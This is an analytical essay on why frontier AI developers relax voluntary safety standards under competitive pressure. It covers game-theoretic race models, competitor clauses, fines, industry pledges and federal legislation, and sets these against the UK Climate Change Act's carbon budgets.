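When developers publicly explain why they relaxed a safety standard, they often point to one another. Anthropic mainly justified version 3.0 of its RSP by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. The argument is also convenient, because every developer can make it about the others. Its weight depends on what a company gains by relaxing its standards while its rival maintains its own.

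### Two developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each decide whether to hold to a safety standard or relax it.

| Choices | Counting business only | Counting a shared risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 3 each |
| One relaxes, the other holds | 4 for the one that relaxes, 0 for the other | 2 for the one that relaxes, −2 for the other |
| Both relax | 1 each | −1 each |

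If only business counts, each company does better by relaxing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds and 1 instead of 0 if the rival relaxes. Both therefore relax and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold does not solve it, since each company still gains by breaking its promise.

The last column subtracts 2 from every outcome in which anyone relaxes, to represent the harm each company expects from a disaster that either might cause. A company now does better by holding if it expects its rival to hold (3 against 2), but still does better by relaxing if it expects its rival to relax (−1 against −2). This is an assurance game, in which both want the safe outcome but neither wants to hold alone. With these numbers, a company does better by holding if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold.

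Inspections and open communication may be enough in an assurance game, because they give each side confidence in the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the dilemma as the view of people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The paper objects that these people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes catastrophe more likely and encourages opponents to race. If the paper is right, the real game is closer to the last column. But a company bears only part of the harm from a disaster. If its own share were less than 1 in this example, relaxing alone would again yield more than 3, and the dilemma would return.

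Repetition can also keep a standard in place. Suppose each company keeps the standard as long as the other did last time, and otherwise relaxes for good. Even in the business-only game, a company that relaxes gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Relaxing is worthwhile only if the next round matters less than a third as much to the company as this one. Companies that release models every few months usually have many rounds ahead of them, unless they expect one model to settle the contest.

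### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a contest of that kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

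In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en)

and teams choose full safety if the result is 1 or more. With µ = 1 and enmity at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0 and 60 per cent. A larger µ also reduces the danger, because skill then decides more of the race and corner-cutting less.

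The model's least intuitive result is that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team has a reason to cut corners when a rival is close behind, but it can act on that reason only if it knows the rival is close.

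This is awkward for audits and Risk Reports, which show competitors how far a developer has got, and it supports McCandlish's defence of redacting METR's evidence. But the result concerns knowledge of capability, and the teams in the model cannot make agreements about safety. A developer could publish its safeguards and give the most sensitive capability results only to a regulator.

Racing also harms the racers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each firm's expected payoff. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two fully informed firms can each expect one sixth, but each would get one half if both chose complete safety. The paper explores an agreement to give away a large part of any extreme profits, which would make winning the race less valuable.

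Armstrong and his co-authors leave out much of the real AI market. Their race happens once and has one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing models side by side and soon replace them. Their teams don't have to worry about customers or regulators, and safety work slows them down but costs no money. The researchers suggest adding different levels of enmity and uncertain information about capability. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

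A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), spreads the race over many rounds and assumes that safety costs money and slows developers down. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that ignored safety, which fits a faulty product better than an AI that helps somebody make a weapon.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea on people. Participants took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but if the finding applies to companies, a regulator should watch the developers in second and third place at least as closely as the leader.

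### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a company's standard depend on what its rivals do, and the details determine how easily the company can escape.

Anthropic's clause began as a narrow emergency exception. Version 2.0 of the RSP widened it to cover any case in which a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to act. Version 3.0 reversed the default, so the stronger future safeguards apply only if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

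The reversal matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only after concluding that a rival had fallen short, so the strong safeguards stayed in place when it was uncertain. Under version 3.0, the same uncertainty leaves weaker safeguards in place, and nobody has to claim that a rival has fallen short.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, on four conditions:

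- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than version 2.0 of the RSP in one useful way, because it applies only after a rival has released a model, which outsiders can see. Under the RSP, Anthropic could act on a guess about a competitor's unreleased work. The third condition is the weakest, because it measures only the risk added once the rival's model is already out. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met all four conditions.

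Such clauses can pull every developer down towards the least careful one. Imagine an inspector scores safeguards out of 100, and three developers score 90, 80 and 50. The third releases a dangerous model. If the other two may relax as long as they score higher than the third, both can drop to 55 without breaking a promise. This can happen even if neither wanted it, because each may have reasoned correctly that its own relaxation added little to the danger.

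OpenAI's fourth condition prevents one kind of spiral, because two companies that must each keep stronger safeguards than the other cannot take turns undercutting each other. But that works only if they agree on whose safeguards are stronger. One company might have better filters against dangerous requests and the other better protection against theft. If each gives more weight to its own strength, both can loosen their safeguards while sincerely claiming to be the more careful company.

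The case for a competitor clause is that it can deter rivals from relaxing their safeguards. A company has less to gain from relaxing if it knows that doing so would release everyone else from their commitments, as in the repeated game. The clause does little to deter a developer that is far behind and has few safeguards, because that developer has little to lose if the leaders relax theirs too.

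A conditional promise is most fragile when it requires every rival to join. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic, describes a slowdown pledge of this kind that the company made in June 2026. The post argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. If five rivals are each independently 80 per cent likely to join, the chance that all five will is only 33 per cent.

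Treaties often avoid this by taking effect only once enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. It also barred members from importing the chemicals from non-members, so staying out became more expensive as others joined. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified it. An AI pledge could similarly take effect once developers with most of the world's frontier computing power had signed, and governments could deny contracts or advanced chips to those that refused.

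### Matching upwards

Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards at comparable cost, but only if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own. This is a competitor clause that could tighten standards rather than loosen them. Williams and Freund consider the promise a valuable addition and urge other companies to copy it.

The promise could help a rival that wants to be careful but fears the expense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company values a safeguard at 4. The safeguard costs 2, and adopting it alone would also lose the company 3 in business to its competitor. The company would not adopt the safeguard alone, but it would if it expected the competitor to do the same.

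Two companies that have only promised to match each other's safeguards can still wait forever for the other to go first. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence and the cost. It can't match safeguards it doesn't know about, and a rival may have good reason to keep some of its best defences secret, especially those against theft.

Amodei describes a less formal version of the same process, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates mention such practices because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic.

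The spread of safety frameworks is firmer evidence that developers copy one another. Eleven other companies adopted one after Anthropic published the first. But a company that copies a framework can also copy later changes that loosen it, and a copied promise may be weaker in practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

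Amodei also concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. People who consider Anthropic's own standards too low, as Mowshowitz does, will think that influence doesn't justify the acceleration.

### What a fine has to outweigh

A law can change the payoffs directly if the penalty is large enough. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the summer of 2026, earns that in about eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. At the same rate, that is $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. However, the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue had grown fivefold since then, the largest fine would equal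 only about two days of current revenue.

These comparisons show how small the fines are relative to the company, but not whether they deter it. To deter the company, a fine has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule. Often that gain comes from releasing a model sooner, which brings revenue forward but doesn't necessarily add to it.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $250 million a week for 26 weeks, or $6.5 billion, and its safeguards need another six weeks. If the whole selling period moves back by six weeks, the company loses only the interest, about $75 million at 10 per cent a year. But if a rival's next model will make this one obsolete on the same date whether or not the company waits, the company loses six weeks of sales, or $1.5 billion.

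Competition has made the same delay twenty times as expensive, which is the best economic argument for binding all developers at once. If they all have to wait six weeks, the rival's next model also arrives later, and the cost of waiting falls back towards $75 million.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

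The company also has to expect to be caught. A fine of $1.95 billion would deter a developer that stands to save $75 million if the chance of having to pay it were about 4 per cent, but the chance would have to be 77 per cent to deter one that stands to save $1.5 billion. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove 75 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each to reach even $75 million.

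If the authorities have an even chance of noticing a violation and an even chance of proving it, and courts on average impose half the maximum fine, the expected fine is an eighth of the maximum. For the EU fine in this example, that is about $244 million, which would discourage a company from breaking the rules to save interest but not to protect a lead. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence would raise the odds of noticing and proving a violation, and might deter more than a higher maximum would.

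Customers could also punish a careless developer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe developer that is found out earns nothing from the market. Suppose the market is worth 10 in each round, an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a safe one, and safety costs 1. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns 4, while an unsafe one earns 6.7 if nobody finds out. Safety then pays better only if the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent, and any prize for finishing first would raise that figure.

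Real customers seem more forgiving than the model assumes. OpenAI began selling access to Astra less than two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The power to stop a release, which the European Commission has in extreme cases, does not depend on such calculations being correct, because it removes the gain from releasing.

### Pledges that rivals sign together

Rival developers have signed the same promises at least three times in recent years. The first were the voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined the following year, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish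 safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

As written, the Seoul commitments were the mutual promise that an assurance game needs, with no exception for what rivals did. But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody was assigned to check them, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. The commitments probably encouraged more companies to write frameworks, but they did not hold where keeping them would have required the most sacrifice. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and all four were covered by the Seoul commitments.

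The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
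- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord's signatories will meet regularly to agree on updated standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

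The accord has stronger procedures than the Seoul commitments, because it calls for an outside auditor and gives the board a defined role, but its substance is weaker. As The Tribune describes it, the document contains no thresholds and no promise to stop, and the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore both comply even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one.

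Members could use the regular meetings to agree on a common test, or they could settle for whatever the least willing member accepts. Antitrust law limits how far they can go, since competitors that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. Rivals that want to slow down together therefore need the government's help even if they trust one another.

### Federal law and the power of the states

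A law that covers every developer removes the excuse that a rival might not comply, but it also gives the whole industry a single place to lobby for looser rules. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes how industry pressure affected the June 2026 executive order, which offers the government an early look at the most capable models. A draft from May allowed 90 days for the review. Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the final order allows 30 days.

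Amodei now proposes a five-part law that, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would apply only to frontier companies. They would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using one internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside every company, much as bank supervisors do. The law would also require a waiting period before new models can help build their successors, and it would bar models from passing capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

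Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes three types of rules for slowing all developers. Input limits restrict resources such as computing power, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before proceeding, and speed limits restrict how much progress they can make in a given period. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could easily game them. Amodei likewise prefers safety gates to caps on computing power. In his essay, he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to an expert agency. This would postpone the hardest argument, over where to set the thresholds, until valuable models depend on the answer, as OpenAI did with its Critical standard.

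Mowshowitz supports Amodei's requirements for risk reports and audits but doubts they would constrain companies much. He argues that a company that wanted to evade a reporting duty probably could, and cites Anthropic's practice of writing one document for SB 53 and another as its real policy.

Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a federal standard. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports Amodei's objection that states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a tax bill.

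A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Binding rivals does not require a ceiling, because a federal floor applies to all of them and a stricter state law applies equally to every developer it covers. Companies still have a fair argument for a ceiling, because complying with many different state laws is expensive and some of the laws may conflict.

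A ceiling also makes the standard easier to loosen. If Congress or a federal agency later weakened the rules, no state could fill the gap, and SB 53 might already be gone. Under a floor, state laws would stay in force even if the federal rules were weakened. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees and would allow pre-emption only for matters the federal law covers.

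The next Congress may be more receptive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January. Trump could still veto a bill, and his officials would run any agency it created.

### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Amodei wants the law to stop all developers from using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

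The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A pause after each model gives people time to examine it before it starts work on the next one. Amodei argues that even a short pause prevents a new model from starting immediately, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the pause.

The longer wait would put a company acting alone at a much greater disadvantage. If a developer produces a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 76 days to work on its successors before a newer one arrives. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. A rival without such a rule would have the full 90. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

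Competition is a plausible reason for the gap between 14 days and 60, but it may not be the only one. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, and a first experiment can reasonably be short.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps the rule. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and the company decides which projects qualify. Better monitoring tools, for example, might make a model safer and also help staff train a stronger one. An embedded evaluator with access to records of how staff use each model could check the dates fairly easily, but judging the purpose of the work would be harder. Anyone enforcing such a rule by law would have the same problem at every developer.

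### Talks with China

Amodei rejects a full pause because American law cannot bind Chinese developers directly. He still thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat, and he wants to protect its lead with export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China on safety. Leicht also thinks the American lead is large enough that Washington might restrain its own developers without a deal with China.

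When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help in an assurance game, because a government that hears promptly about a rival's accident has less reason to assume the worst, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, since it does not change what either side gains by going faster.

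The two governments' September announcements do not commit either of them to keep a safety standard if the other does. Such a promise would have to cover something each government could verify without seeing the other's models. One candidate is a limit on the size of training runs, although size is an imperfect measure of danger.

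## The UK Climate Change Act as a law that combines these devices

Greenhouse gas emissions can be counted, and the UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* regulates them by combining a fixed baseline, limits set years in advance, an independent adviser, yearly reviews, published reasons and a test for changing the limits. Only a few MPs voted against it.

The Act resembles a developer's safety framework in that those who set the limits must also keep them. The Secretary of State responsible for energy and climate proposes each limit and then has a legal duty to keep the country within it. But the minister also has to deal with an adviser, Parliament and the courts.

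### How the parts work

The Act first required the UK to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100 per cent, or net zero, which means forests and other methods must remove as much gas as the country still emits. Parliament kept 1990 as the reference year, so a minister can't show progress by choosing a recent year with high emissions for comparison.

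Few of the ministers who supported the Act could expect to be in office in 2050. The Act therefore divides the path to 2050 into five-year carbon budgets, each a cap on total emissions in tonnes. The government must set each budget by the end of June in the twelfth year before it begins. MPs approved the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, in the last week of June 2026, as Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'*. That budget requires emissions to fall by about 87 per cent. Because the budgets are set so early, ministers agree to the limits long before they know whose plans the limits will obstruct, and the owners of power stations and factories have time to prepare.

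The Climate Change Committee, an expert body, recommends the level of each carbon budget. Ministers can choose a different level but must publish their reasons. The Committee is only partly independent, since ministers appoint its members and pay for its work. After its chair left in 2023, ministers took about two years to appoint a permanent successor. The Committee can't block a decision, so its influence comes from publishing its advice before ministers decide.

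Each June the Committee also reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply by mid-October. Ministers must prepare policies that will meet the budgets. There is no fine for exceeding a budget, but the government must publish plans to make up the excess later. Campaign groups can ask a court to review whether ministers have met their legal duties.

Each of these parts would be weak alone. A cap for 2040 puts little pressure on a minister who will have left by then, so the yearly report assesses whether current policies are on track to meet it. The report has no legal force, but campaigners can cite its findings in court. Judges are poorly placed to decide how much a country should emit, but they can check a plan against a limit that Parliament has approved.

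### Two attempts to loosen a budget

The first attempt concerned the fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027. Some people in government thought the budget so demanding when it was set in 2011 that they wanted a later review, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 24th May 2024* (2024). Under the Act, the government can alter a budget only if the circumstances behind the original decision have changed significantly. It must also take the Committee's advice and get Parliament's approval. The Committee found no such changes, and in 2014 ministers left the budget alone. Britain is now on track to emit less than the budget allows.

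In 2019 ministers used an easier route. According to the official notes on *Section 17*, a minister may "borrow" up to 1 per cent of the next budget or "bank" any surplus from the last one. Banking is meant to reward early action and needs no vote in Parliament or change in circumstances, but the minister must first seek and consider the Committee's advice.

Britain emitted 384 million tonnes less than its second carbon budget, for 2013 to 2017, allowed. In February 2019 the Climate Change Committee's *Carry-forward of surplus emissions* advised against carrying any of this surplus forward. The surplus came mostly from accounting changes in the EU's emissions trading system and the lasting effects of the recession, and the later budgets were already too loose. The Committee had published tests for such decisions, one of which, according to the environmental news site edie, was whether the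 surplus resulted from early policy.

The government decided to carry 88 million tonnes forward anyway, prompted by the chancellor, Philip Hammond, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Utility Week's *Government faces criticism carbon budget surplus move*. The chairs of two parliamentary committees objected that this went against the Committee's explicit and repeated advice. On 6 June, two days after the newspaper report, the energy minister, Chris Skidmore, wrote that the government had "no intention" of using the surplus to meet the third budget. He said it would hold the tonnes in reserve while officials revised how they counted emissions, then release them.

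The reserve had a reasonable purpose. The Committee on Climate Change's *Response to decision on carry-forward of surplus emissions from second carbon budget* (2019) explains that the revisions concerned peatland and the rates for converting other gases into carbon dioxide. If officials start counting gas that escapes from drained peat, the national total rises even though actual emissions have not. A percentage cut stays comparable because they can recalculate 1990 in the same way, but a cap in tonnes does not change. The explanation still puzzled some analysts. A spokesman told Climate Home News' *Climate Weekly* that recounting might put the country over its budget on paper, and Simon Evans of the news site Carbon Brief replied that compliance with the second budget had been settled when it ended in 2017.

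The decision raised the legal cap for the third budget from 2,544 to 2,632 million tonnes. Emissions on the Act's measure were 2,153 million tonnes, so the budget would have been met without the reserve. The UK Government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024) compared emissions with the original cap, as Skidmore had promised.

Because the cap was set in tonnes, anyone could see that the government had relaxed it by about 3.5 per cent. Critics could cite the Committee's advice from four months earlier, and the publicity may have persuaded ministers to narrow the decision's purpose. But nobody could veto it. The government could lawfully have let emissions reach 2,600 million tonnes, which was above the original limit, and only a minister's promise would have stood in its way.

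Ministers faced the same choice again over the third budget's surplus of 391 million tonnes. Gabbatiss (2024), in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'*, calculated that banking all of it would enlarge the fourth budget by a fifth and let emissions rise by as much as 15 per cent from their 2022 level. edie's *'The right thing to do'* reports that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been considering this since the year before. The Committee again advised against it, and in May 2024 ministers agreed. They gave up little by forgoing the surplus, since they already expected to meet the fourth budget without it.

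These episodes support requiring a legal test for changes rather than relying on advice alone. The budget stayed in place when ministers had to show that circumstances had changed, but when they only had to consider advice, they overruled it. Parliament could limit this discretion by allowing ministers to carry forward only the part of a surplus that the Committee attributes to policy.

### Budgets met, and why

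| Budget | Cap, in million tonnes | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | Met, with 1 per cent to spare |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | Met, with 14 per cent to spare |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | Met, with 15 per cent to spare |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | Well on track |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | Credible policies in place |
| 2033–2037 | 965, including international flights and shipping | Credible or moderately risky plans for about three fifths of the cuts |

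British emissions in 2025 were 50 per cent below their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), and most of the fall came after 2008. This is consistent with the Act working, but several other things also changed in those years.

Electricity accounts for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, mainly because Britain stopped burning coal and built wind farms. A carbon tax, EU pollution rules and subsidies drove much of this. Ministers might have adopted some of those policies without the Act, although its carbon budgets gave them a reason to. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan (2021) interviewed people closely involved in British climate policy, who credited the Act with keeping climate change on the agenda and helping to change the power sector. Interviews can help show how officials made decisions, but not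 what emissions would have been under a different law.

The Act contributed even less to the surpluses. Gabbatiss reports that about half of the third budget's surplus came from a tighter EU cap than planners had expected, and most of the rest from a weak economy and the pandemic. The cap affected the budget because, until 2020, the Act counted Britain's share of the EU cap for power stations and heavy industry instead of what those plants emitted. In 2018 they emitted 128 million tonnes, but the national account recorded Britain's share, which was 152 million. When the EU tightened the cap, the recorded British total fell regardless of how much the plants emitted.

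The budgets also became less demanding relative to the goal. Governments set the fourth and fifth budgets for the old target of an 80 per cent cut and did not tighten them after the target became net zero in 2019. The Committee now says that Britain must beat both by a good margin to stay on course for net zero. A government can therefore obey the law while falling behind the law's own target, even if nobody loosens a budget.

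### Inadequate plans in court

In 2022 the campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy in the High Court. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the emissions cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. The minister had approved the strategy without knowing how much each policy contributed or how the government would make up the rest. The court ruled that this breached the Act and ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

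The groups sued over the replacement too. In May 2024 the court ruled that the minister had assumed every policy would work in full, because officials had not told him enough about the risk that some would fail. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

In both cases the judges examined what the minister knew when he made the decision. The rulings forced the government to produce better information but not to cut emissions faster. The Climate Change Committee found that the third plan projects slower cuts in transport and buildings than the second, partly because progress had been slow and partly because ministers had reduced their ambitions.

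The third plan meets the sixth budget on paper by assuming that machinery to capture carbon dioxide at the source or remove it from the air will expand steeply after 2030, but it gives little detail on how. A minister who must show that policies will meet a distant cap can fill the gap with measures that a successor will have to deliver. The plan's policies also fall 17 per cent short of the cuts required by Britain's 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement, a pledge that lies outside the Act. The pledge is stricter than the budgets for the same years, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that ministers work harder to show compliance when a court can check.

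Ministers can reply to the Climate Change Committee's recommendations without adopting them. In November 2026, Parliament's Energy Security and Net Zero Committee criticised the government for failing to act on advice about preparing the country for a hotter climate.

### The campaign for repeal

All the main parties supported the Act for most of its life, and a Conservative government passed the net-zero target in 2019. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next election. She argued that it had raised costs without reducing global emissions. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025), written on behalf of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre in London, disputes her case.

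Her argument resembles the one Anthropic made for version 3.0 of its RSP. Britain produces about 1 per cent of the world's emissions, so it bears the cost of cutting its own while most of the benefit depends on other countries cutting theirs. That is a reason to doubt the value of acting alone, but it is not evidence that emissions do less harm than Parliament believed in 2008.

Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that Reform UK, a right-wing party, has also promised to abandon net-zero policies. Both parties opposed the seventh budget, which passed comfortably with support from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, as due to propose repeal on 2 September, but his party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes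 the proposal, writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that Bowie had just become his party's energy spokesman and that the slot is meant for backbenchers, so parliamentary protocol may explain why the party dropped the plan.

The Act is an ordinary statute, so a simple majority in both houses can repeal it along with every future budget. The duty to give reasons and the test for altering a budget restrain a government that accepts the Act, but one elected to abolish it would not need to satisfy either. The prospect of repeal can do damage before any vote. The Climate Change Committee warned in June that weakening policies during political uncertainty could undermine investment. But companies that have already invested have a reason to defend the Act, because they built their plans around it.

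### The same parts in AI

AI developers and governments have something like most of these parts, but in different hands.

| Part of the Act | Nearest counterpart for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 baseline | Dated baselines at OpenAI (2021 and 2024) and Anthropic (2018–2024) | Protection against the company changing its own baseline |
| Net zero by 2050 | None | A legal limit on total risk |
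| Budgets set twelve years ahead | Capability thresholds in company frameworks | A deadline for setting the next threshold and its safeguards |
| Climate Change Committee | The EU's panel of 60 experts, Britain's AI Security Institute, METR | Regular public advice on how strict the standard should be |
| Yearly report and reply | Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR's reviews, the AI Safety Index | A duty to answer what outsiders find |
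| Reasons for rejecting advice | SB 53's justification for changes | Independent advice to compare the reasons with |
| Test for altering a budget | The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement | A test that applies before the change |
| Review by a court | Action by California's attorney general or the European Commission | A way for citizens to challenge a weak plan |

The missing deadline probably matters most. A rule like the Act's would have required OpenAI to settle the safeguards for its Critical threshold by a set date, with expert advice already published. The Act sets each budget about twelve years, or more than two budget periods, before it starts. Twelve years would be far too long for AI, but the notice could be measured in model generations instead. If a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024, as OpenAI's framework implies, setting safeguards two and a half generations ahead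 would have given about a year's notice. If progress doubled in speed, it would give six months.

The Act's test for changing a budget would also need rewriting for an AI law. When ministers set a budget, they must consider the competitiveness of British industry and circumstances abroad as well as climate science. A significant change in any of these might therefore justify a looser budget. Anthropic could have passed such a test in February 2026 by pointing to its rivals and to American politics. To rule out that argument, an AI law would need something closer to the Clean Water Act's exception for new information.

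AI safety standards should have no counterpart to banking. Carbon dioxide does much the same damage whether a country emits it this year or next, so a tonne saved early can reasonably offset a tonne emitted later. But guarding one model unusually well doesn't make it any safer for a developer to leave the next one exposed. The duty to make up an excess later doesn't transfer to AI either, because nobody can recover stolen model weights.

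### Counting danger

Under the Act, officials convert each greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so a tonne of methane currently counts as 28 tonnes. The conversion involves judgement because the rate depends on the period chosen. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air much sooner. Emissions estimates can also change. When scientists improved their estimates for peatland, British land as a whole changed in the accounts from absorbing greenhouse gases to emitting them, back to 1990. But outside scientists work out the conversion rates, and every country that reports to the United Nations uses similar methods.

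Nobody has a comparable rate for converting help with a virus into help with a cyberattack. Even the expected-harm estimates by Anterola and colleagues include no figure for biological weapons. Without a common unit, a law can't set one cap for all dangerous capabilities, and an adviser can't say that a company has used up 90 per cent of its allowance.

A single total might be undesirable anyway, because a developer could then offset a dangerous gain in biology with better cyber safeguards. Separate limits for each danger would avoid that, but they would also create more arguments about measurement. The Committee's argument with ministers in 2019 shows that such disputes can arise even when the unit is a tonne of emissions.

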